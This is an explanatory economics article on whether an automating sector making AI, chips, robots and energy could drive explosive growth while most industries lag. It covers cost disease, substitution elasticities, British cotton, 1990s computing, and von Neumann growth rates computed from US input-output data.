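# Explosive growth led by a fast-automating sector while most industries lag

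## What is the claim that a fast-automating sector could speed up the whole economy?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Tom Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, enough to double every 20 to 30 years. Over about the past two decades, some economists and AI researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human work could make growth about ten times faster. A common objection is that most industries adopt new technology slowly, and that hospitals, schools and building firms would hold back total growth however good the AI became. In reply to this objection, the claim about a fast-automating sector is that total growth could accelerate even while those industries lag.

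The strongest form of the claim is that some industries could speed up the whole economy by automating their own work, even if all other industries (the lagging industries) carried on much as before. The automating industries (the fast sector) are those that produce AI, chips, energy, robots and the machinery for all of these. Today a manufacturer who doubles the number of factories gains little, because there are no workers to staff the new ones. If robots and AI systems can staff them, and the fast sector makes those too, then the sector can reinvest its output in its own expansion and its growth can compound. The sector starts small, but if it keeps doubling while the rest of the economy stands still, it eventually produces most of total output, which then grows nearly as fast as the sector does.

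Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the boldest recent version of this claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that such a sector would need neither human labour nor inputs from the non-automated economy, and estimates that it could double its physical output about once a year. He thinks this speed does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. His argument assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, but relies very little on other industries adopting it. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, assumes somewhat less capable AI, good enough at engineering to run an automated core of mines and factories. That core would still buy what it could not make, such as semiconductors, from outside.

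### The terms, with small numbers

*Explosive growth* means total output growing by about 30% a year or more. A quantity growing continuously at rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, which is 35 years at 2%, 23 years at 3% and 2.3 years at 30%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the 30% threshold for gross world product, the sum of all countries' output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

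Output here means *value added*, what a producer sells minus what it buys from other producers. Suppose a mine sells ore for 60, a steelmaker turns the ore into steel worth 100, and a robot maker turns the steel into a robot worth 180. Their value added is 60, 40 and 80, which sums to the robot's price. The ore and the steel are *intermediate goods*, used up in making something else, and the robot is a *final good*. Buying the robot counts as *consumption* if a household uses it to fold laundry and as *investment* if a factory uses it to build more robots. Both are part of gross domestic product (GDP), so a sector that sells only to its own expanding factories can still add to measured output.

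A sector's *output share* is its part of total value added at current prices. Suppose the fast sector starts with an output share of 2% in an economy of 100 and doubles every year, while the lagging industries stay at 98. The total grows by 2% in the first year. In the sixth year it grows by 40%, from 162 to 226, even though no lagging firm has adopted any automation.

The example holds prices fixed, but much of the dispute is about what happens when they change. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily buyers replace one good with another as relative prices change. Suppose people spend equal amounts on manufactured goods and human nursing, and manufactured goods become half as expensive relative to nursing. With an elasticity of 2, people buy four times as many manufactured goods relative to nursing, and the goods' share of spending rises to two thirds. With an elasticity of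 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as many, and the share falls to about 41%. Economists call the long-run version of this second case *cost disease*, after William Baumol. Industries with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive and can take a growing share of spending. A fast-automating sector could then produce far more robots each year and still shrink as a share of the economy.

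### How far ordinary firms have got

The assumption that most industries will lag fits US survey data fairly well so far. The main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. Since then, it has asked whether they use AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The mid-2025 adoption rate of about 9% is therefore not comparable with figures collected after the change.

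On the broader question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% from mid-December to early May, with 20% to 23% of firms expecting to use AI within six months. The trade outlet TechInformed reports that a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper put the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

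These numbers probably overstate automation, since a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a warehouse run by robots. They may also understate how many people already work with AI. The 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

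The surveys offer much less support for the other half of the premise, that one sector will automate quickly. AI use is highest in large firms and knowledge-intensive industries, whereas the economy Binder describes consists mostly of machinery, materials, energy and factories, with robotic arms, excavators and cranes doing the work. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents raises the adoption rate but does nothing to automate that kind of production.

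### From Hanson's model to self-reproducing industry

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) adds machines that can fill human jobs to a standard growth model. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and growth depends on general technology and ordinary capital. Once they are cheap enough to replace workers, the number of machine workers can grow as fast as demand requires, which the human population cannot. With computer prices halving every two years and otherwise cautious parameters, growth in the model jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. In another version, some jobs stay exclusively human, so the weight of human labour in production drops from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero. Output then doubles every 27 months, or grows about 31% a year, which is barely in the explosive range. Even in a favourable model,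 then, a small remaining role for human labour can slow growth considerably.

Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, gave the fullest treatment of the objections in a 2023 review. They weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine counterarguments. One of the three arguments is that more output funds more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again.

Another needs no new ideas at all and comes closest to the fast-sector claim. Let an economy invest a share s of its output in ordinary capital and in AI workers, each of which costs c dollars and does the work of one person. With technology frozen and slow depreciation, output grows by more than 30% a year if

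c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. An investment share of 20% would then be enough, which is in line with what Western countries have historically saved. This result is fragile because the estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies and depends heavily on the figure for the brain. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, c rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. However, hardware prices have been halving roughly every two and a half years, which reduces c.

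Their argument about partial automation bears most directly on lagging industries. Let f be the fraction of tasks that resist automation, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one. Suppose that the automated tasks become practically free and that all remaining workers and machines move to the others. Rewritten in terms of σ, their formula has output rising by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

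If a tenth of tasks cannot be automated and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If σ is near zero, so that production needs every task in fixed proportion, output rises tenfold. There is some reason to doubt the formula. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range for σ of 0.45 to 0.87, and at the upper end output would rise about fifty-million-fold, because the formula assumes unlimited input on the automated tasks. The range also comes from work on capital and labour in the United States, and there is no strong reason to think that tasks substitute for one another as easily as capital and labour do. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise tenfold at most.

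Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, partly because the gains would be so tempting. They cite England's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers, which smugglers got around for decades before it was repealed in the 1840s. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, also plays down limits on energy and land, because present use is far from what is physically possible. It takes more seriously the chance that AI proves too unreliable to work unsupervised. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks for that reason, and the other tasks depended heavily on those, explosive growth might well not happen. Overall, it puts the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

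Later work looks more closely at machines that build machines. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek separate automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from automating research, which lets machines improve themselves. They find that automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, while automating research alone may not. (The research loop has its own literature, including Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*.) Binder's 2026 series then applied government production data to the self-replicating case. It opens with *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, and in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* the existing economy supplies a small autonomous sector that later outgrows it. Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen,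 and so are claims about technology more than about economics. That seems right for full automation, but it does not settle what happens if only one group of industries is automated.

### What the doubters say

Most of the doubt comes from a point that Aghion, Jones and Jones draw from Baumol, that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what an economy does well. Jones and Tonetti call these hard-to-improve tasks weak links. In their accounting, automation explains essentially all of the productivity growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023, yet the least productive tasks still constrain the total.

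In *The Great Inflection?*, economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether AI could cause explosive growth. Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line on which every station must finish. If half the stations are automated and the displaced workers are retrained for the other half, the line's speed doubles, but only once. If another 1% of tasks is automated each year while each task gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2% indefinitely, which is roughly what happened through electrification and computing. Clancy thinks growth could escape this steady rate if automation became much faster or covered every task. If AI can do most human work, he puts the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, while Besiroglu puts it at 65%.

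The fast-sector claim applies the latter option to part of the economy, with every task automated inside a closed loop of industries and none automated outside it. No past wave of automation closed such a loop, so the historical record that Clancy cites is weaker evidence here than it first looks. It is uncertain whether such a loop exists. A commenter on *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* objected that nearly every product lies within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a self-contained core would have to be about as large and varied as a big country's economy. The essay's author agreed that the core would be very big, but replied that it could still be far smaller than present manufacturing, most of which serves consumers.

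Samuel Hammond argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, because people are the final consumers of what an economy makes. He adds that rapid growth in one industry need not carry over to the whole economy, because customers eventually have enough of one product, such as pizza, and want another, such as hamburgers.

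### Delay, limit and measurement

People in this debate often conflate three questions: whether slow adoption delays the acceleration, whether it limits the acceleration, and whether official statistics would show the acceleration.

Binder argues that a few years of slow diffusion matter little compared with the uncertainty over when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. This is true for a sector that reproduces itself, because a late start doesn't change its growth rate. But it fails for the partial-automation argument, where the gain happens only once and slow diffusion spreads it over more years. A 100-fold rise in output is growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but 4.7% if it takes a century. For growth to average 30% a year, the whole rise would have to happen within about seventeen years. People disagree about how long the physical side of automation would take. In Asterisk's *How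 Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

Whether lagging industries limit the acceleration depends on what the fast sector must buy from them and sell to them, and has little to do with how quickly they adopt AI themselves. A hospital that never uses AI doesn't hold back a robot factory, but a grid operator that takes eight years to connect the factory might, and so might a shortage of customers.

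The two sides do not always forecast the same quantity. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the output figures that statistical agencies produce. Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean much. If output of robots, steel and electricity doubled every year for a decade while official GDP grew by 6%, Binder would have been right, but there would have been no explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

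## When does a small, fast-growing sector raise total growth?

A sector can double its physical output every year and still add little to total growth if buyers spend little on what it makes. Total growth is an average of the growth of the economy's parts, and each part counts in proportion to its output share. If the fast sector has a share s and grows at a rate g_F, while the lagging industries grow at a rate g_L, total growth is

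g = s × g_F + (1 − s) × g_L.

Suppose the fast sector starts with 2% of output and grows 70% a year, while the lagging industries grow 2%. Total growth at the start is 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 2%, or 3.4%. Total growth would reach 30% when the fast sector's share of output reached 41%. That threshold would be 29% if the sector grew 100% a year, and 85% if it grew 35% a year.

So a great deal depends on how the share moves. A sector gains share by selling more and loses it by selling more cheaply. If π is the rate at which the fast sector's prices fall relative to everyone else's, then

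growth of s/(1 − s) = (g_F − g_L) − π.

This holds exactly for continuous rates. With yearly rates, we multiply growth factors instead. In the example, the fast sector's quantity relative to the rest grows by a factor of 1.70/1.02, or about 1.67, each year. A 40% yearly fall in its relative price would exactly offset that growth and keep the sector's share at 2%.

### The same sector at different prices

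If relative prices stay constant, total growth in the example rises from 3.4% to about 16% after five years and passes 30% after seven, when the sector makes up 42% of output. If the sector's relative price falls 35% a year, its physical output still grows 41-fold over seven years, but its share of output reaches only about 3.5% and total growth only 4.3%. If the price falls 45% a year, the share shrinks to 1.1% and total growth ends up lower than it began.

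| Yearly fall in relative price | Elasticity that would produce it | Share after 7 years | Total growth after 7 years | Years until total growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unlimited | 42% | 31% | 7 |
| 22.5% | 2 | 11% | 9.4% | 14 |
| 35% | 1.19 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 44 |
| 40% | 1 | 2% | 3.4% | Never |
| 45% | 0.85 | 1.1% | 2.7% | Never |

The sector would surely run out of materials or energy long before the 44 years in the third row had passed, since by then it would be producing about 14 billion times its initial output. An elasticity slightly above one therefore raises the sector's share without making growth explosive. At an elasticity of 2, the sector would need to expand about 1,500-fold, which is at least conceivable.

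The top row most resembles the simple story of a sector that doubles until it dominates. This case requires buyers to treat the sector's output as a perfect substitute for everything else, so that the thousandth robot is worth as many haircuts as the first.

### Why the price falls and how buyers respond

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, derive the link between prices and shares. In their model, industries use the same production technique but differ in how fast total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) rises. Workers and capital move freely between industries, so wages and returns are equal everywhere, and competition passes each productivity gain on to buyers. An industry's price relative to another's therefore falls at the rate by which its productivity growth exceeds the other's.

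If that rate is π and the elasticity of substitution between consumer goods is ε, the relative quantity consumed grows at επ and relative spending grows at (ε − 1)π. When ε is below one, the faster industry loses share of spending, and a larger π makes it lose share more quickly. The elasticities in the table come from this rule.

For broad groups of goods, there is decent evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below one. Ngai and Pissarides cite earlier work comparing manufactured goods with services, which found that shares of spending changed a lot while shares of physical consumption changed little, as one would expect if people want the two in fairly stable proportions. They add that the elasticity can easily exceed one within a narrower group, such as typewriters and electronic word processors. The elasticity for the fast sector's products also depends on what they replace.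 A robot arm may replace a human welder almost perfectly, but manufactured goods as a whole are a poor replacement for a nurse.

New uses can keep the elasticity high for longer than these comparisons suggest. When a good is expensive, a lower price opens up uses that nobody could afford before, and total spending on the good rises. Once people have plenty of it, further price cuts mostly reduce what they spend. A sector that kept inventing products could stay in the first phase for some time, since each new product would begin its own cycle. That makes the historical elasticity between manufactures and services a somewhat pessimistic guide, though it is hard to say by how much. (New products also create difficulties for the official growth figures.)

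The fast sector's relative prices can fall even without productivity growth. If robots build robots, and each new one takes as much material and machine time as the last, their number can still grow much faster than the number of human workers. Anything that needs human work then becomes expensive relative to anything robots can make.

### Cost disease in three models

The most pessimistic model is in Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). It splits the economy into a part where output per hour never rises and a part where it rises at a constant rate r. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, always takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, because playing it faster would make the performance worse. Since wages are the same in both parts, the cost of the concert rises without limit relative to the cost of a product from the growing part, such as an air conditioner.

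The effect on growth depends on demand. If the elasticity is one, people go on dividing their spending as before and workers stay where they are, while stagnant output dwindles relative to the rest. If the two outputs must stay in a fixed ratio, workers drain into the stagnant part, and total output grows at

r / (1 + K e^(rt)),

where K is the initial number of workers in the stagnant part for each worker in the other. With equal numbers at the start and r at 4%, growth begins at 2% a year and falls to about 0.5% after fifty years. Raising r to 50% makes growth begin at 25%, but it falls to 0.3% within ten years. Total output can at most double in either case. For a fast sector that begins with 2% of the workers, the ceiling is about 2% above the starting level, however fast the sector improves.

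Baumol derives the decline towards zero only for this second case, which he says might arise from subsidies or from demand that barely responds to price. His model also leaves out capital. Ngai and Pissarides include it and find that workers still move to the slowest-improving consumer industries, but that total output, measured in units of capital goods, can grow at a steady rate while they do.

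A later model lets the boundary between the two parts move. In Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the others, with an elasticity between tasks below one. If the elasticity is 0.5, the value of automated output relative to the rest is

(β / (1 − β))² ÷ (K / L),

where K is now the stock of machines and L the number of workers. Automating more tasks raises the automated share. Adding machines lowers it, because what they produce becomes cheap. If half of all tasks are automated and the number of machines per worker doubles, the automated fraction has to rise to about 59% just to keep the automated share where it was. If machines per worker doubled every year for ten years, it would have to reach 97%.

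This is a serious problem for the claim about a fast sector, which assumes that most of the economy will be slow to automate. With these elasticities, an industry that multiplies its machines while the range of automated tasks barely widens will lose share. Aghion and colleagues also work through a case where a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Total output grows steadily, but the automated share of output levels off at around a third, even though almost no tasks are left for people. Industries that automated early, such as agriculture, shrink as a share of output, and newly automated goods fill the gap. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough to tell which of these two effects would be larger in general.

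*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy that automates both production and research at rates based on US history. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches at least 5% a year in every scenario, yet output is only 4% above its old path by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The path over those 75 years looks much the same whether people keep doing a few tasks forever or income eventually becomes infinite.

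These figures deserve limited weight. The paper is very preliminary by its own description, and its estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated come from asking ChatGPT. More importantly, the simulation is fitted to past automation and includes no episode in which a group of industries stopped needing workers altogether. Still, the simulation gives some reason to doubt that the acceleration would be visible early on.

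### What changes if the output is reinvested

The cost-disease argument is mostly about what people consume. Machines used to build more machines do not compete with services such as nursing for household spending, at least not directly.

In the model of Ngai and Pissarides, a low elasticity of substitution between consumer goods moves workers out of fast-improving consumer industries but not out of capital-goods production. The share of workers making capital goods equals the economy's saving rate, which is constant on the steady path. Eventually, all other workers make the one consumer good that improves most slowly. A fast-improving sector that makes capital goods therefore keeps its share of employment, but it doesn't come to dominate the economy, because the saving rate is always lower than capital's share of income. If capital earns a third of income, investment stays below a third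 of output.

The limit comes partly from the assumption that making capital goods takes human labour. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider the case where machines alone can build machines, but consumer goods still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in making consumer goods is one, and machines have a weight of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. For example, if the stock grows 60% a year, consumption grows 20%.

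Total growth is the average of the growth rates of investment and consumer output, weighted by their shares of total output. If half of all machines build other machines, investment is a quarter of total output, because a machine must earn as much in that use as it would making consumer goods. With investment growing at 60% and consumer output at 20%, total growth is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The economy reaches the explosive threshold even though its consumer industries still depend on human workers. But those industries must absorb a rapidly growing number of machines per worker, so they would probably have to change too.

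Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies on an elasticity of exactly one. If the elasticity is lower, consumption can grow only about as fast as technology raises human workers' productivity, and machines earn a shrinking share of consumer spending. The price of a machine that builds machines ultimately depends on what the machines descended from it can earn. The value of investment would therefore fall along with those earnings unless an ever larger share of the stock of machines went into building more machines. Reinvestment can postpone the problem of falling prices for as long as investors are willing to fund it.

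### When the expanding industry supplies other industries

In *Must the growth rate decline?*, Nicholas Oulton (1999) identifies a gap in Baumol's argument by showing that slow industries drag down growth only if they sell to final consumers. He compares an economy that makes cars and haircuts with one that makes cars and business services, where carmakers buy all the services.

Suppose productivity grows 3% a year in carmaking and 1% in the other industry, and the other industry's share of workers rises from 10% to 40%. Total productivity growth falls from 2.8% to 2.2% in the haircut economy but rises from 3.1% to 3.4% in the business-services economy, where cars are the only final product. There, an improvement in carmaking raises the output from everything that goes into a car, including the services, so it adds 3 percentage points to total growth however many people work in services.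 The improvement in services adds another 0.1 points when the industry employs 10% of workers and 0.4 points when it employs 40%.

The general rule is to weight each industry's productivity growth by its total sales divided by the economy's final output. These weights, named after the economist Evsey Domar, add up to more than one because they include what firms sell to each other. In the 1990 US input-output tables cited by Ngai and Pissarides, 48% of output went to other firms as intermediate goods, 43% to consumption and 9% to investment.

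Oulton tests the idea on British data. Between 1979 and 1995, the weight of financial and business services rose from 8% to 20%. Their productivity grew more slowly than the economy's average, but the shift still added 0.08 percentage points a year to total productivity growth, which averaged 0.94% over 1973–95. The effect is small, and it requires at least some productivity growth in the expanding industry. In US finance, insurance and real estate, the available figures show productivity falling between 1977 and 1991, although that may reflect poor measurement of output. Baumol later accepted Oulton's theoretical point.

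The result means that a slow industry can grow as a supplier to robot factories without lowering average growth the way haircuts do, though it may not be able to supply them quickly enough. A small supplier still adds little to total growth. If an industry's sales equal 2% of final output and its productivity rises 50% a year, it adds only one percentage point.

That weight rises only if buyers respond strongly to the falling price. Oulton's condition is that the elasticity of substitution between the purchased input and labour exceeds one in the industries that buy the input. This elasticity differs from the one between robots and nursing in household budgets, and there is a reasonable case that it is higher, because a law firm choosing between an AI system and another clerk is closer to choosing between two suppliers than between two kinds of goods.

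Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate*, model an extreme case in which AI can perfectly replace some workers but cannot replace others at all. An AI sector sells to producers of final goods, who buy no AI until its productivity passes a threshold. AI then gradually displaces the replaceable workers, and its share of costs rises quickly until it has taken over all of their tasks.

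If the tasks AI can perform made up 30% of costs, AI's share can't exceed 30%, and each further doubling of its productivity raises final output by about 23%, a large effect by ordinary standards. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between AI-performed tasks and the remaining human tasks is one. If it were lower, AI's share would start to fall once AI had replaced every worker it could.

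### Cotton and iron in Britain

The early British Industrial Revolution is the classic case of spectacular growth in a few industries and modest growth overall. In his 1985 book *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts estimates that cotton output grew about 13% a year in the 1780s. Cotton had made up about 2.6% of industrial value added in 1770. At that weight, 13% growth in cotton adds a third of a percentage point to industrial growth, and less to the growth of the whole economy. Iron also grew faster than industry as a whole and had a small weight.

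In *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), Crafts and Harley put total growth at about 1.4% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier estimated roughly 2.1% and 3.1%. The later estimates are lower partly because they give cotton a weight closer to its real importance at the time.

By 1801, cotton's share of industrial value added had risen to about 17% even though its price was falling, as happens with a good whose elasticity is above one. Export markets helped considerably. But cotton's growth slowed to between 4% and 7% a year over the next three decades. The fast-sector claim requires growth to stay high while the share rises, which happened only briefly in cotton.

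The precedent is limited because cotton mills could not build more cotton mills and needed a worker for every few machines, so no closed loop kept the growth going. Some historians also think that progress was wider than the aggregate figures suggest. Peter Temin argued in 1997 that Britain's exports of many other manufactured goods pointed to improvements well beyond cotton and iron.

### Computers and semiconductors after 1995

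Computing is a closer match than cotton because it has improved far faster and for far longer. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, without making anyone 100 million times as productive. Transistors per user grew roughly 45% a year over about fifty years, while US growth stayed near its long-run rate of about 2%.

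Computers visibly raised total growth in one period, the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate that the stock of computer hardware in US business grew about 36% a year from 1996 to 1999. Hardware earned about 1.8% of business income, so it contributed roughly 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in business output. All information technology capital, including software and communications equipment, contributed 1.1 of the 4.8 percentage points of annual growth.

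Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and Oliner and Sichel attribute around two thirds of this to information technology. About 0.45 points came from businesses using more of it, and about 0.26 from faster productivity growth in making computers and the semiconductors inside them. Falling prices limited this contribution. Dale Jorgenson (2001) finds in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* that computer prices fell about 32% a year between 1995 and 1999, so the enormous growth in quantities did little to increase computing's share of spending.

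This is evidence that a sector with a share of a few percent can add a full percentage point to growth, far more than cotton added at first. It also counts against the strong form of the fast-sector claim, in which other industries carry on much as before, because most of the gain came from the use of computers in those industries. US productivity growth slowed again from about 2004, while chips kept improving.

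## How fast could the sector reproduce its own factories, chips, robots and power plants?

The examples so far assumed that the fast sector grows 70% a year. How fast it could grow depends on how much of its own output it uses up, how much equipment it needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum from these quantities. This *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can expand if all their output goes back into production and people consume nothing.

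### Growth with one good

Imagine an economy with a single product that serves as both raw material and machinery. Making one unit a year uses up a units as inputs and d units as replacements for worn-out machines, and it takes a stock of b units of machinery. The remaining 1 − a − d units can become new machinery. Every b units of new machinery add one unit to yearly output, so output grows at

g = (1 − a − d) / b.

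If a is 0.5, d is 0.07 and b is 0.7, then 0.43 units are left over and g is 0.61 a year, which means doubling in 1.1 years. (The rates in this section are continuous, so at 0.61 a year output is 84% higher after twelve months.)

Halving b would double the growth rate, while machines that never wore out would raise it only to 0.71. The formula leaves out human workers, so it suits only an economy that can manufacture its own workers.

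### Growth with many industries

Real industries depend on one another's products. Each industry's output has to cover what the others use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital. If all industries grow at the same rate g, this gives

x = A x + D x + g B x.

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Each entry of the matrix A is the amount of one product that an industry uses up per unit of its own output, such as the steel that goes into a car. The entries of D are the amounts that replace worn-out capital, and those of B are the capital stock itself, again per unit of yearly output. Rearranging gives

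(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x,

where I is the identity matrix. The left-hand side is all the production it would take to build the economy's capital from scratch, including the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Solving the equation means finding a mix of industries that could do this in 1/g years.

The vector x is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left, so multiplying it by the matrix changes its size but not its proportions. The matching eigenvalue is 1/g. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix has an eigenvector in which no industry has negative output. One divided by that eigenvalue is the von Neumann growth rate.

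A two-industry example illustrates the result. Suppose making a unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials and requires a stock of one machine. Making a machine uses up 0.4 units of materials and requires a stock of half a machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy grows fastest, at a rate of 0.9 a year, when it makes two machines for every unit of materials. If making materials required twice as many machines, the growth rate would fall to 0.57. Doubling the machines needed by a smaller industry would reduce growth much less.

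The unit of measurement does not affect g. Repricing a good rescales the matrices but leaves the eigenvalue unchanged, so statisticians can record steel in dollars or in tons. The falling prices that complicate the analysis of total growth therefore do not affect g, but because g ignores prices, we cannot infer from it how fast GDP would grow.

### The rate for the United States

Binder fills in these matrices with US government data in Part 1 of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). His figures for A cover 398 industries and come from the 2017 *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. For B and D he uses official estimates of each industry's equipment and buildings, divided into about 60 asset types. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion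 to $34 trillion.

The tables contain no industry that makes robot workers, so Binder adds one, along with a computing industry that runs the AI. He assembles the robot maker's inputs from four existing industries, giving the most weight to machinery and electronics. Every other industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robots in proportion to the part of that bill that pays for physical work. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees who cost $70,000 a year each. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces the thinking of about 130 such employees.

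The table gives his results as annual growth rates, and each row adds a further cost to those already counted in the rows above. "Emergency" use means staffing every plant day and night, as in wartime, with realistic breaks for maintenance.

| | Plants used as at present | Full capacity within present shifts | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
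| Robots and computing at a price | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run its plants at a rate between emergency use and nonstop operation, the last two columns. After all the adjustments, the economy would double in 1.2 years at emergency use and in about nine months if plants never stopped, compared with about a year and a half at present plant use.

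These rates of physical output assume full automation and are not forecasts. They describe an economy that consumes nothing and already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which the present economy does not have. Full automation here covers every industry in the supply chain, down to the law firms and accountants that factories hire. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, which seems a fair description of what this kind of calculation can do.

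In the fastest-growing economy, construction would make up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing would make up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder warns against reading these shares too literally, since prices would change a great deal. Still, a sector that automated chip plants and data centres but not construction would lack the largest industry in that economy.

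As a check, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He leaves out Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. The others range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States is also at 0.54, somewhat below the 0.61 from the detailed tables, probably because broad categories combine industries that need very different amounts of capital. So the result isn't peculiar to American industry, but the check can't reveal errors in the method because it uses nearly the same one. Binder lacks reliable data for China, but guesses that its rate would be somewhat higher because its industries use more labour and less capital.

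The method may understate what it would cost to equip a new factory, because the official capital figures are net of depreciation. A ten-year-old lathe, for example, might have lost most of its value but still turn out nearly as many parts as a new one. In the one-good example, raising b from 0.7 to 1 lowers growth from 0.61 to 0.43. But part of the recorded depreciation reflects machines becoming obsolete, which would not happen if technology stood still, as Binder assumes. Correcting for that would raise growth. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

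### The price of robots and computing

By Binder's figures, a firm in this model would pay only about $1,100 a year for the computing that replaces a $70,000 employee. His later article claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate.

His own table in Part 1 suggests that growth would slow considerably if a robot body cost $300,000 and each replaced worker took ten times as much computing. At present plant use, growth would drop from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to just over two. At emergency use, growth would drop from 0.79 to 0.46. Both falls exceed 40%, before any allowance for mining costs or delays, so "not significantly" is the wrong description. The broad conclusion survives, because an economy growing at 0.33 would still expand 39% a year.

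The tenfold case is not especially pessimistic either. Binder estimates that humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which he attributes to small production volumes and extensive custom engineering. He thinks mass production could bring the price below $100,000, by analogy with cars, and notes that Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000.

The computing estimate is much less certain. It relies on a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would plausibly match a human brain, but gave a range spanning a factor of 10,000. Binder's hardware cost per replaced worker is about $3,300, roughly a fifth of what Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for an AI worker.

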